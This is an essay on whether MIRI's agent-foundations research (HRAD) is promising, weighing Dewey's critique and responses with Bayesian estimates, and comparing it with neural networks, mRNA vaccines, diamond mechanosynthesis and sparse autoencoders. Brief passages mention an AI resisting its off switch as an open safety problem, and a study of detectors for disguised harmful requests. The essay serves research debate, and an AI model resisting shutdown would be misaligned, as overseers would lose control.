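Dewey looked for cases where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone design the system, predict its behaviour or fix its faults, but found none. The closest work was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight, and AIXI, which extends it to decision-making agents. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work. He considered this much weaker evidence for HRAD than an application would have been.

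Dewey also said that if HRAD were likely to apply to advanced systems, some axiomatic descriptions or early HRAD results should apply to current ones, especially if advanced systems turn out to resemble current ones. This premise is why the record counts as evidence against HRAD.

That last qualification matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that advanced AI will resemble the systems of 2017, and that HRAD has a 40% chance of being applicable either way. If it is applicable, the chance that someone would have applied an early result by 2017 is 70% if advanced AI resembles the systems of that year, and 10% if it doesn't. If HRAD isn't applicable, nobody ever applies it. The lack of applications then lowers the probability that HRAD is applicable from 0.40 to

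$$\frac{0.6\times0.4\times0.3+0.4\times0.4\times0.9}{0.6\times0.4\times0.3+0.4\times0.4\times0.9+0.6}=0.26.$$

Two thirds of that 0.26 comes from the possibility that advanced AI will be unlike the AI of 2017. Dewey likewise said that a large portion of his credence rested on this possibility, and that he didn't know how to get much evidence about HRAD in that case.

Before Dewey wrote, MIRI's researchers had rejected the premise that early results should apply to current systems. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked twelve reviewers to assess some MIRI papers, and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, responded to the reviews one by one in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016). When a reviewer complained that an algorithm would take exponential time, Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He argued that even a very slow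 algorithm was progress, because the existing theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all.

In an email written before the reviews came in, which Soares reproduced, Yudkowsky described the order of events he expected. His example was an AI with an off switch. Researchers first notice that making an AI indifferent to whether people use the switch is an open problem. They then solve it for a system with unlimited computing power. They find a version that works with the machine learning of the day only "much later", and he thought actual gains in safety might take a long time.

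Since Yudkowsky wrote this in advance, it deserves more weight than an excuse invented afterwards, and it makes HRAD's lack of practical results unsurprising. But it also weakens the case for HRAD. Dewey asked whether HRAD would help around the time that advanced AI becomes possible, and a programme whose useful results are far off may not produce them by then. In the waiting model, a low yearly chance of results explains the lack of results so far, but it also makes results in time less likely.

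Yudkowsky had a partial answer to this. He expected the techniques that people eventually use to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, that readers would think they could have come up with themselves. Such a technique might move from theory to practice quickly once someone found it. But nobody can say when someone will find it, so his answer gives little reason to expect the technique before the deadline.

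Soares hoped, more ambitiously, that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI comes first. He compared this change to the shift from expert systems, which follow rules written by people, to deep learning. If MIRI could cause a change that large, it wouldn't matter whether HRAD applied to the systems of 2017. In the example above, this is a reason to put more weight on advanced AI being different from those systems, though the change would be a very large achievement for a small research group.

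### The concession about effort

Dewey conceded that people might not have put enough effort into axiomatic descriptions, for reasons unrelated to their promise, but he thought it more likely that the approach wasn't very promising. He wrote that serious attempts to apply such descriptions would be very informative and were the most likely way for his credence in HRAD to rise. Because he said what could raise his credence, he passes the consistency test that the imagined critic of approach B failed.

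In 2026, a commenter under an earlier instalment of Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* wrote that only MIRI and a few academics had come close to trying to build a physics-like theory of intelligence, while enormous effort had gone into deep learning. The lack of effort spent developing the theory would explain why it is incomplete. To explain why the existing parts lack applications, a defender would have to show that hardly anybody tried to apply them.

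Dewey had some evidence that people did try. He concluded from conversations and his own reading that when researchers described modern machine learning in axiomatic terms, they usually learned less about their systems than from other theoretical and experimental work. Those disappointing attempts count against HRAD more than the years in which nobody tried. He didn't say how many attempts there were, so it is hard to tell how much more.

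He also had doubts that don't depend on the record. An axiomatic description might require too much computation for any practical system, and an approximation might lose the properties that made the description attractive. He said he hadn't gathered evidence about this. Soares had used approximation to argue the other way. He agreed that real systems will rely on heuristics, but said that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates a method that wouldn't work. Both can be right, since knowing that an ideal is flawed is useful even if nobody can build the corrected one.

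### Shannon, Turing and Bayes

Soares answered Dewey in a comment under the 2017 post. He thought AIXI had had limited influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as a preference for simple hypotheses and backtracking tree search, which follows one branch of possibilities and then returns to try another. Someone who already knew these ideas gained little from seeing them combined. As examples of useful basic theory, he pointed instead to the work of Thomas Bayes, Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory.

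The reply about AIXI is plausible, and it makes AIXI's lack of applications weaker evidence against HRAD. But if AIXI had little to add even assuming that axiomatic theory is valuable, it is a poor test of that value, and the argument has to rest on the remaining examples.

Soares thought the usefulness of Bayes's work in AI suggested that AI was the kind of problem that has a basic theory. Bayesian justifications help people design machine learning methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way. The two cases are analogous because logical uncertainty is a gap in the same theory of probability that had already proved useful.

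Shannon, Turing and Bayes are well known because they succeeded, so estimating HRAD's chances from such cases would also require knowing how many attempts at a basic theory failed. Dewey had acknowledged that basic science has an outstanding record, with Maxwell, Einstein and Turing among his examples. But he was asking about complete axiomatic descriptions of AI systems, a much narrower group with a much worse record. Soares placed HRAD in a wider and more successful group, and neither gave a decisive reason to prefer one group to the other.

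### What the lack of advocates shows

Dewey's second reservation was that HRAD had fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. He relied mainly on the 2016 reviews, for which Open Philanthropy had consulted eight outside reviewers and its four technical advisers. Open Philanthropy came away with the impression that HRAD had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work, but called this conclusion "particularly tentative".

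The obvious alternative explanation is that MIRI is outside academia and its researchers write in an unfamiliar style. If reviewers had been reacting to style, Dewey would have expected careless and dismissive reviews, but most of the reviews described the papers accurately, and some reviewers thought one paper novel and impressive. He also noticed that academics had taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as how to make AI systems tolerate errors in their goals. Anyone who blames MIRI's isolation would have to explain why it hurt HRAD so much more than those topics.

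This is good reasoning, but Dewey also gave a counterexample. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, yet it had won few advocates among philosophers, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He thought HRAD was different because a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely thought well of it, and he had no comparable outside evidence of HRAD's quality. But if good work by MIRI had failed to attract specialists once, it could happen again, so HRAD's lack of advocates can't be very strong evidence against it.

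Before the reviews, Soares also predicted that people would probably fault one of the papers for not using standard simplifications, because MIRI wanted to solve a slightly different problem from the usual one. A reviewer later made a criticism of that kind. An objection that both a believer and a sceptic expected does little to settle which of them is right. But Soares agreed with other complaints, including that one of the results added little to existing knowledge.

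The missing applications and AI researchers' lack of interest in HRAD also overlap as evidence. Dewey expected that HRAD would interest these researchers much more if it applied to current systems. If he was right, their lack of interest is partly a consequence of the missing applications, and a critic can't count both at full strength. Dewey didn't do this, since even if the whole fall from 25% to 20% had come from the lack of advocates, the likelihood ratio would be only 0.75. His respect for MIRI's staff counted in HRAD's favor, and he thought it would be a mistake to give their view of HRAD a credence as low as 1%.

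### A rival that few people had criticised

Dewey preferred a rival approach, learning to reason from humans, which would train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. He drew mainly on the work of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. If people had endorsed each step of the system's reasoning, it could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of endorsed steps. It could also check with humans in unfamiliar situations. It wouldn't need a perfect model of human judgement, since even a vague one would show that people don't want to be killed.

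Dewey also liked how well this fitted the AI research of the time. HRAD needed researchers to notice and formally solve every critical problem beforehand, while a system that learned from people might cope with problems nobody had foreseen.

A commenter under Dewey's post objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because it was newer. The commenter estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. People find more problems with an approach as they examine it, so one that hardly anyone has examined will have few known problems, whether or not it is sound. A comparison should use the problems that people would find in each approach after similar scrutiny.

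Christiano replied that his approach was also easier to criticise because it was much more concrete, and he was already writing code that people could examine for flaws. He also thought that many of its problems would eventually appear in MIRI's approach, since Solomonoff induction, for example, has reliability problems much like those of machine learning. Dewey added that he found Christiano's reasons easier to follow than MIRI's. This did not persuade the commenter, because an argument is usually easier to follow before its author has had to answer objections to it.

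Both sides have a point, and the exchange weakens Dewey's 75% without reversing it. It also bears on his remark that serious problems with learning to reason from humans would make him more pessimistic about technical alignment research in general but more optimistic that HRAD would be helpful.

Conservation of expected evidence requires an update of this kind. If the rival's promise lowers the estimate of HRAD's usefulness, the rival's failure must raise it. Suppose Dewey saw a 25% chance that the rival would run into serious problems, which would raise his estimate from 10% to the 20% he had assigned to a world with little other alignment research. The rival's success would then have to lower his estimate to about 7%, since 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.10.

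Christiano's point about shared problems implies that the failure of learning from humans would strengthen the case for HRAD only if it came from a problem that HRAD does not also need to solve. If learning from humans fails because nobody can make learned systems reliable in new situations, and HRAD needs a solution to the same problem, then the failure counts against both.

### Is intelligence more like momentum or fitness?

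The argument about applications reflects an underlying disagreement about what kind of thing intelligence is. In 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo tried to describe this disagreement by contrasting momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with precise equations and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no biologist can write down a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo called the belief that intelligence resembles momentum "realism about rationality", and he traced his doubts about MIRI's research to his doubts about that belief.

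If Ngo was right, HRAD would have trouble however long people worked on it, and its lack of applications would be a sign of the underlying problem. But Abram Demski, who worked on this research at MIRI, denied that it depended on rationality being like momentum. He thought rationality was closer to fitness. Biologists can't calculate an organism's fitness exactly, but they still had good reason to want the theory of evolution, which uses the concept, and Demski wanted an equivalent theory for agents.

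Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, divided MIRI's position into three claims: that researchers can learn more about ideal rationality, that what they learn will help people build AI systems they understand better, and that they will learn it in time to affect real systems. Shah accepted the first claim, partly agreed with the second, and rejected the third.

Shah doubted that the theory would help much, because complicated technology rests on many layers of abstraction. A programmer can add two numbers without thinking about logic gates because the layers underneath almost never fail. He argued that an imprecise theory can support reasoning about things directly related to it, but that people can't build several more layers on it because the errors multiply. He pictured MIRI's theory affecting machine learning, which would then affect advanced AI, and thought this was already too many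 steps for an imprecise theory.

Another participant replied that people do build on imprecise theories. Business schools teach rough theories of management, and companies that follow the advice seem to become more productive. Shah agreed, but said this was reasoning about something directly related to the theory. Demski pointed to computer security, where engineers can do without an exact model of an attacker if they have an argument that rests on few assumptions, each very likely. Shah responded that the assumptions would still have to be about the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory couldn't give anyone much confidence in assumptions about something so far removed from it.

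Demski was almost as pessimistic as Shah about whether such a theory would arrive in time. He was even more pessimistic about making advanced AI safe without one, so he worked on the assumption that it would. Soares had similarly thought that much of his disagreement with the reviewers was about how hard alignment would be without a principled understanding, and Dewey had wondered whether he and MIRI differed mainly over the other options. Two people can agree that HRAD will probably be late and still disagree about whether to work on it, because they disagree about how promising the alternatives are.

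### The argument in 2025

By 2025 people usually called this kind of research agent foundations, and its critics were still asking about applications. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025), who does this research, tried to explain why it was neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He wrote that it was hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant. Researchers in the field study powerful agents, which don't exist yet, and he thought they lacked understanding of the information they already had more than they lacked data.

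An anonymous commenter objected that researchers can already run cheap experiments on AI models that are somewhat intelligent and agent-like, and can also observe humans. The commenter asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency about the first powerful AI systems if it yields no insight into either. This objection again relies on Dewey's premise about early results, which had become harder to reject because the models of 2025 were much closer to the systems that the theory is meant to describe.

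Altair's position amounts to saying that applications are missing because agents aren't yet powerful enough. He didn't say how powerful they would have to be, so it is hard to tell when a lack of applications should start to count against the theory. He clarified that he meant experiments in a narrow sense, and that he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality. He had worked for a little over three years without reaching a theory that made strong claims, and wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more, which at least gives a rough date for reassessing the work.

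The commenter also pointed out that people hear about the pure mathematics that later proved useful, and not about the rest. The same selection affects Soares's examples. A reader called aysja replied that most experiments lead nowhere either, and that counting successes ignores how valuable they are. Turing machines and information theory may be worth many failures. This is a good argument for funding such work, but it doesn't show that any particular theory is more likely to succeed.

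Another commenter, Nate Showell, complained that agent foundations had persistently failed to connect its idealised models to real systems. Cole Wyeth, who works on such theories, offered a possible connection. He had predicted that large language models, without special training, would do reasonably well at a prediction task based on Solomonoff induction, and they apparently did. He also cited a 2025 paper by Peter Bloem, which he hadn't yet looked into. As Wyeth understood it, Bloem had found that first training a model on a similar task made it better at predicting text.

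Wyeth's prediction could have failed, which makes it better evidence than a description fitted afterwards. Dewey had already accepted in 2017 that one might describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but he doubted that the description would help anyone understand how the network works or how it might fail. Bloem's result, if Wyeth has it right, goes a little further, because it concerns a way to train a better model. But the improvement is in capability, not safety, and Solomonoff induction is decades older than HRAD. Wyeth himself called the connection very loose. The result should therefore raise Dewey's estimate only slightly.

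### MIRI's change of course and training from human feedback

MIRI's plans changed more than once. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, commented on Ngo's earlier instalment that around 2013 MIRI intended to build a safe, self-improving AI with a small team, and that by 2016 it was moving towards a more limited system that would carry out one decisive task. Ngo suspected that Wei Dai was overstating the extent to which the original plan was MIRI's strategy. By 2024 MIRI had shifted its main effort to policy and public communication because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

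The judgement of MIRI's well-informed staff counts against HRAD, but mostly as evidence about how soon it might succeed. MIRI had lost hope in technical alignment research generally, including rival approaches, so its move away from HRAD is weaker evidence about how HRAD compares with them.

Meanwhile, the rival approach, or something like it, had become a huge practical success in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Ngo (2026), in a later instalment of *What just happened?*, recounts how Christiano and others developed this method for language models at OpenAI. He cites a comparison in which people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. He thinks the method helped make ChatGPT usable.

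Ngo also argues that this engineering work quickly became disconnected from the theoretical proposals that had motivated it. The rival approach in Dewey's comparison was meant to teach a model *reasoning* that people would endorse step by step, but a model can learn to give answers that people like without reasoning that way. The success of human feedback in commercial products is therefore weaker evidence for learning to reason from humans than it seems.

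Assessments of how well current methods make models safe are mixed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, such as how well they follow their written specifications, but that this improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes and models remain vulnerable to people who try to make them misbehave. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* says language models have made the problem look easier than it did five years earlier, but guesses that the work is only 10% to 20% done and not on course to finish in time. Both assessments are personal judgements about alignment as a whole, so neither isolates the effect of human feedback.

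Some of these developments raise Dewey's estimate and others lower it. In the earlier example, raising the chance of serious problems with the rival from 25% to 50% would raise the estimate for HRAD from 10% to about 13%. But advanced AI has also turned out to resemble the AI of 2017. Ngo writes that the field has come much closer to human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. In the example about applications, this resemblance lowers the probability that HRAD is applicable from 0.26 to 0.17. Reducing the 13% in the same proportion gives about 8%, before counting the further years without applications. The inputs are invented, so only the directions of these changes deserve much trust.

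Ngo, the critic who compared intelligence to fitness in 2018, has moved the other way. In 2026 he wrote that he was excited about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks that other people would build without understanding them. This use differs from designing a safe AI from scratch, and it would apply the theory to neural networks, HRAD's old rival. It also makes Dewey's demand more pressing, since a theory meant for neural networks ought to offer some insight into the ones that already exist. Others commenting on the earlier instalment remained doubtful. One early contributor to the field called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" without much connection to the AI systems now in development.

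### Why fund an approach with a 10% chance?

Dewey still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some HRAD work. Other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it, so if it turned out to matter, a grant would have made a difference. MIRI could also expand with more money alone, while most technical safety research also needed a lot of staff time.

That difference can be large enough to outweigh a low probability. Suppose a grant raises the chance that HRAD reaches maturity by 5 percentage points, and mature HRAD has a 10% chance of significantly helping. The grant then raises the chance that HRAD significantly helps by 0.5 points. Suppose also that the same grant to a popular rival would raise the rival's chance of success by only 0.1 points, because it would mostly replace money that someone else was about to give. HRAD would then be the better use of the grant.

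Dewey saw a substantial drawback to funding HRAD. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants to come from drawing more people who understood machine learning into AI safety, and he thought HRAD was poor at this because so few AI researchers cared for it, so he was considerably more enthusiastic about funding other work.

Dewey concluded that HRAD should get enough support for researchers to keep gathering evidence about whether it could apply to advanced AI, and for others in the field to come across it and perhaps be persuaded. People would then have a reasonable chance of finding out if HRAD was more important than it looked. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this, and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

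## Four approaches with long unproductive periods

It is too early to say whether HRAD will matter, but for some other approaches we can compare what people concluded during the years without results with what happened afterwards. Neural networks and messenger RNA medicines eventually succeeded, while the attempt to build diamond atom by atom stalled. The usefulness of sparse autoencoders, a much younger method for studying the internal workings of AI models, is still disputed.

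### Neural networks

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about neural networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. They proved that these networks can't do some apparently easy things, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but at the time nobody had a good way to train them, and Minsky and Papert guessed that extra layers wouldn't help much.

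Most AI researchers were then working on the symbolic approach, which gives a program facts and rules written by people. According to Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, this approach was dominant from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. Toward the end of that period, companies were buying expert systems built this way. Meanwhile, a small number of researchers developed most of what modern neural networks need. One part was backpropagation, which calculates how each connection should change to reduce the network's errors. According to Hooker, it was available in 1963, and other researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Networks designed for images followed in 1982, and by 1989 researchers were training them with backpropagation.

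By the late 1990s banks were using one of these networks to read handwritten cheques. But handwriting was still one of the field's best demonstrations ten years later, and hardly anyone saw it as a step towards general intelligence. Around 1990 Minsky wrote in *Logical vs. Analogical* that purely connectionist systems (those made only of neural networks) were "inherently deficient" at reasoning, though he thought purely symbolic systems had an inherent weakness too. Papert (1988) admitted that he was not a neutral observer, since the usual history gave him a part in a fairy tale about two rival sister sciences. He suspected that the fairy tale made connectionism more exciting.

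Yudkowsky was also unimpressed by neural networks. In an essay that MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* dates to 17 November 2008, he argued that logical and connectionist AI were only two designs among many. He said that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years, but added that he didn't think this fact by itself supported any particular conclusion. His mistake was instead to expect that some third kind of approach, neither symbolic nor connectionist, would reach milestones such as beating the best Go players, even though that approach had no results either.

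In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. The competition supplied more than a million labelled pictures for training, which would have been very hard to collect before the web.

Hooker attributes most of the delay to hardware. Ordinary processors are slow at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need, because they move data through a narrow channel. Several groups built specialised computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of the working ones were designed for the logic programming used in symbolic AI, and others were too expensive to keep improving. In the 2000s researchers began using graphics chips, which do these multiplications well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another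 team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker calls this a "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were poorly suited to the available hardware for decades before that changed, and Hooker thinks other approaches may be at the same disadvantage now. Capsule networks, for instance, which were designed to fix some weaknesses of standard image networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that now dominate AI. Hooker concedes that it's hard to know whether any particular idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

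The hardware explanation for neural networks' lack of results passes the main test for a threshold, because its supporters gave it in advance. In the early 1980s they were already arguing, partly from what biologists knew about brains, that the approach needed massively parallel computing. Suppose someone in 2005 had accepted this and thought that, if neural networks could work, the chance of a major success in each year since 1969 was only 0.5%. If they had started with a 50% chance that neural networks could work, 36 years without a major success would have lowered it to 46%. With a yearly chance of 5%, it would have fallen to 14%.

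It would still have been hard to know which of these forecasters to believe. The pseudonymous writer gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, asks whether the people who ignored connectionism were wrong or just unlucky, and can't think of a graph that should have changed their minds. Supercomputers could have run impressive demonstrations years earlier if anyone had known the right techniques. But finding those techniques took many failed experiments, which nobody would pay for until they were almost free. gwern calls this an "epistemic trap". A very general method does worst when computers are weak, so it loses to methods with more human knowledge built in. It then loses its funding, which makes it look even worse.

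Because of the trap, early failure was weak evidence against neural networks. But gwern admits that in the 1980s an appeal to faster computers would have sounded like wishful thinking. gwern also doubts that better luck would have helped much. If Minsky hadn't pointed out the problems with perceptrons, someone else would have, and inventing backpropagation in the 1950s would have achieved little without computers to run it on. Hooker puts more weight on choices about which hardware to build. Both agree that computing power was the main limit, and the sudden improvement once graphics chips arrived supports this view.

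### Messenger RNA medicines

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. An mRNA medicine gives the patient's cells instructions for making a useful protein, such as a piece of a virus that prepares the immune system to fight that virus.

In 1990 Jon Wolff and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, and the muscles made the protein it encoded. Three years later a French team used mRNA wrapped in tiny fatty bubbles to provoke an immune response to influenza in mice. The first mRNA products for the general public were the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna Covid-19 vaccines, which arrived in December 2020, thirty years after Wolff's experiment.

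There were good reasons to doubt mRNA in the 1990s. It breaks down quickly, cells don't easily take it in, and injecting it tends to cause inflammation. DNA is much sturdier and had also worked in Wolff's mice, so many researchers preferred it. Meanwhile, makers of conventional vaccines were bringing out new products. The biochemist Katalin Karikó couldn't get grants for her mRNA research, and in 1995 the University of Pennsylvania demoted her.

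Researchers then removed the obstacles one at a time. In 2005 Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman showed that mRNA with slightly altered chemical building blocks provoked a much weaker immune reaction, and in 2008 they reported that one such change also made cells produce more protein. Other groups were developing lipid nanoparticles, fatty particles that protect RNA and carry it into cells. In 2018 American regulators approved a medicine that used them to deliver a different kind of RNA. Researchers studying earlier coronaviruses had also learned how to lock their spike protein into the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. When the pandemic began, governments and companies provided the money, and tens of thousands of people volunteered for trials.

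The two vaccines prevented about 95% and 94% of symptomatic cases in their main trials. In 2021 the German company CureVac tested a vaccine that also used lipid nanoparticles but left the mRNA's building blocks unaltered, and it prevented only about 48%. This suggests that the chemical change mattered, but CureVac also used a lower dose and its volunteers faced newer variants, which may explain part of the difference.

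mRNA medicines required solving more than one problem, like the several-part goals in Davidson's models. Suppose there were three problems, and each unsolved one had a 5% chance of being solved in any given year. The chance of having solved all three would be 0.54³, or about 15%, after 15 years and 48% after 30. An initial 50% estimate that the approach could work would fall to 46% after 15 years without success, compared with 32% if only one problem had needed solving.

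mRNA researchers also had much more to show for the wait than this count implies. They had animals making the right proteins from the start, and by 2008 they had a published answer to one of the main objections. An outsider didn't need faith in a distant threshold to become more optimistic. DNA vaccines, the favourite of the 1990s, reached horses in 2005 but didn't get authorisation for people until 2021, so the better-looking rival of the time lost the race to human use.

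### Diamond mechanosynthesis

Drexler proposed that tiny machines could build products molecule by molecule. Diamond mechanosynthesis was an attempt to take the first step, by using a very fine tip to press carbon atoms onto a diamond surface in chosen positions. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began the Nanofactory Collaboration to develop it. They planned to demonstrate the technique, use it to assemble complex structures, run many assemblers in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

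Almost everything the collaboration published was theory or computer simulation. One paper studied a tip that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and deposits them there. The pair has to bond to the surface and then break away from the tip, because a tip this small can't simply release it. In the simulations, the pair often came back up with the tip instead. The operation failed four times out of five with germanium in the tip and every time with silicon. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time, but only an experiment could show whether it would work in practice.

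Only one experimental team joined. Its leader, the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty, had criticised Drexler's ideas in a debate in 2004 and thought even the simplest proposed reaction was "practically near-impossible", but he was willing to try. Work began in 2008. After ten months on diamond, the team had a few poor images of the surface. The microscope's tip kept losing its shape. The usual repair is to push the tip gently into the sample, but diamond is too hard for that, so the researchers had to repair the tip on a piece of metal and move it back. They switched to silicon and managed to operate an atomic-scale switch by mechanical force. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

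Researchers using biological molecules made more progress. They learned to fold DNA into cubes, spheres and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to target tumours in mice. Protein engineers can now predict the shapes of many proteins by computer and design new ones. These achievements bring some of Drexler's goals closer by a different method, but are little evidence of whether anyone can use a tip to do chemistry on diamond.

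Enthusiasts had expected much faster progress. In 1995, Drexler gave 2015 as a rough date for molecular nanotechnology, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would come by 2010. Yudkowsky's guess was far too optimistic, though in 2008 he was too pessimistic about neural networks.

The most careful published estimate comes from Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*. Ben Snodin gives a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He adds about 3% for the case in which such AI does come first:

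$$0.16\times0.50\times0.40\approx0.03.$$

The three numbers are the chance of transformative AI by 2040, the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and the chance that AI then delivers it in time. The total is 4–5%. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2040 would get 10% from the same formula, before adding the 1–2%. Snodin calls his numbers "very made up". They cover any technology that could do what Drexler imagined, including ones based on proteins, so the chance for diamond mechanosynthesis alone must be lower.

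He also guesses that in 35 years researchers have come about 10% of the way to atomically precise manufacturing, Drexler's version of the technology. At that pace, the rest would take another 315 years. But his median date for advanced nanotechnology, if it is possible, is around 2110, so he expects progress to speed up a great deal, perhaps because of AI.

People disagree about why the record is so poor. Drexler and the writer Adam Keiper blamed American funding, which they thought had gone to ordinary materials science instead. The National Research Council had called for experiments in a 2006 review, but few followed. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* questioned the funding explanation, noting that Moriarty had found money for his experiments, and so had the founders of Singularity University, which taught people about the technology's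 possible consequences. Freitas and Merkle had carried on publishing long theoretical works.

Moriarty's experience suggests that the lack of results is due more to technical difficulty than to lack of funding, since his team had money and still couldn't get clear pictures of the surface. But ten months' work by one team is very little effort for such an ambitious goal, so this is only modest evidence about what a large programme could do. It also applies mainly to diamond. One reader of Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* pointed out that Drexler had chosen diamond as a hard test case and thought silicon and germanium surfaces would be easier.

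Snodin counts it in the technology's favour that nobody has shown it to be impossible, despite some attention to the question. A sceptic in the discussion of his post replied that scientists who conclude that Drexler's designs won't work have little reason to publish, because a refutation wouldn't help their careers. If so, the lack of a published refutation is only weak evidence that the designs are sound. The sceptic also mentioned measurements that found far more friction in tiny carbon bearings than Drexler had calculated, and thought even a 1% chance by 2040 was astonishingly high. The reply was that it's very hard to justify being 99.99% sure of anything like this. That may be true, but it means the 1–2% estimate partly reflects how much forecasters trust their own judgment.

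### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and most of the individual numbers have no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a recognisable concept. Interest grew quickly after promising papers in 2023. The approach has therefore gone only a few years without clear practical success, but many people have worked on it in that time.

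In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful for practical work. They reasoned that if the method would eventually help with ambitious tasks, it should already make something new possible. Dewey had made the same assumption about HRAD, but it is safer here because sparse autoencoders are meant for studying models that already exist.

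The team compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes for detecting when a user is asking a model for something harmful, using Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A linear probe is about as simple as a detector can be. It adds up the model's internal numbers using weights learned from labelled examples. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for a harder test, which had different sets of prompts and new tricks for disguising harmful requests or making harmless ones look harmful. They expected a detector using only a few meaningful features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe, which might pick up accidental patterns.

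The opposite happened. In the table, a score of 1 means the detector always ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The lower rows show how much worse a linear probe did when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's internal numbers.

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the linear probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
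| Loss with the original autoencoder | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with an autoencoder adapted to chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Detectors that used a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples well. Detectors that used about 20 features fit them well, but were noticeably worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Adapting the autoencoders to conversations closed only about half the gap. The losses in the table suggest that the autoencoders discarded some of the relevant information.

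Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and they moved most of their effort elsewhere. They still thought the method had some use. It had helped them notice, for example, that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by checking for questions. Because they fixed such problems before training the linear probes, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the autoencoders. The team also became unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should have outperformed the probes, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If it isn't, the result is weaker evidence against the method than they expected when they designed the comparison.

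They put more weight on the pattern across groups. Others had also reported disappointing results, on probing more widely, on making models forget things and on steering what models say. Suppose sparse autoencoders would have a 40% chance of beating simpler methods on any given task if they were a big step forward, and a 5% chance if they weren't. If we started out thinking it 50% likely that they were a big step forward, one failure would lower that to 39%, and four independent failures would lower it to 14%. But two of the four projects were about probing, so their failures may not be independent, and counting them as one gives 20%.

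*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the wider study of probing. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed good at finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods could do nearly as well. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers repeatedly got a promising result, looked hard for a better baseline, and found that the advantage disappeared. They had wanted the autoencoders to succeed, so the negative result is hard to attribute to bias against the method.

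*Position* (2025), a paper defending sparse autoencoders, replies that these failures all involve acting on concepts people already know. If you're looking for harmful intent, you can label examples and train a detector directly. The paper argues that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. The distinction is reasonable, and Smith and colleagues had also been hopeful about exploratory uses. But the paper made this argument after the negative results, and Kantamneni and colleagues had already matched some of the autoencoders' discoveries about data with simpler methods. The argument would be more convincing if autoencoders now repeatedly found important things that people using other methods had missed.

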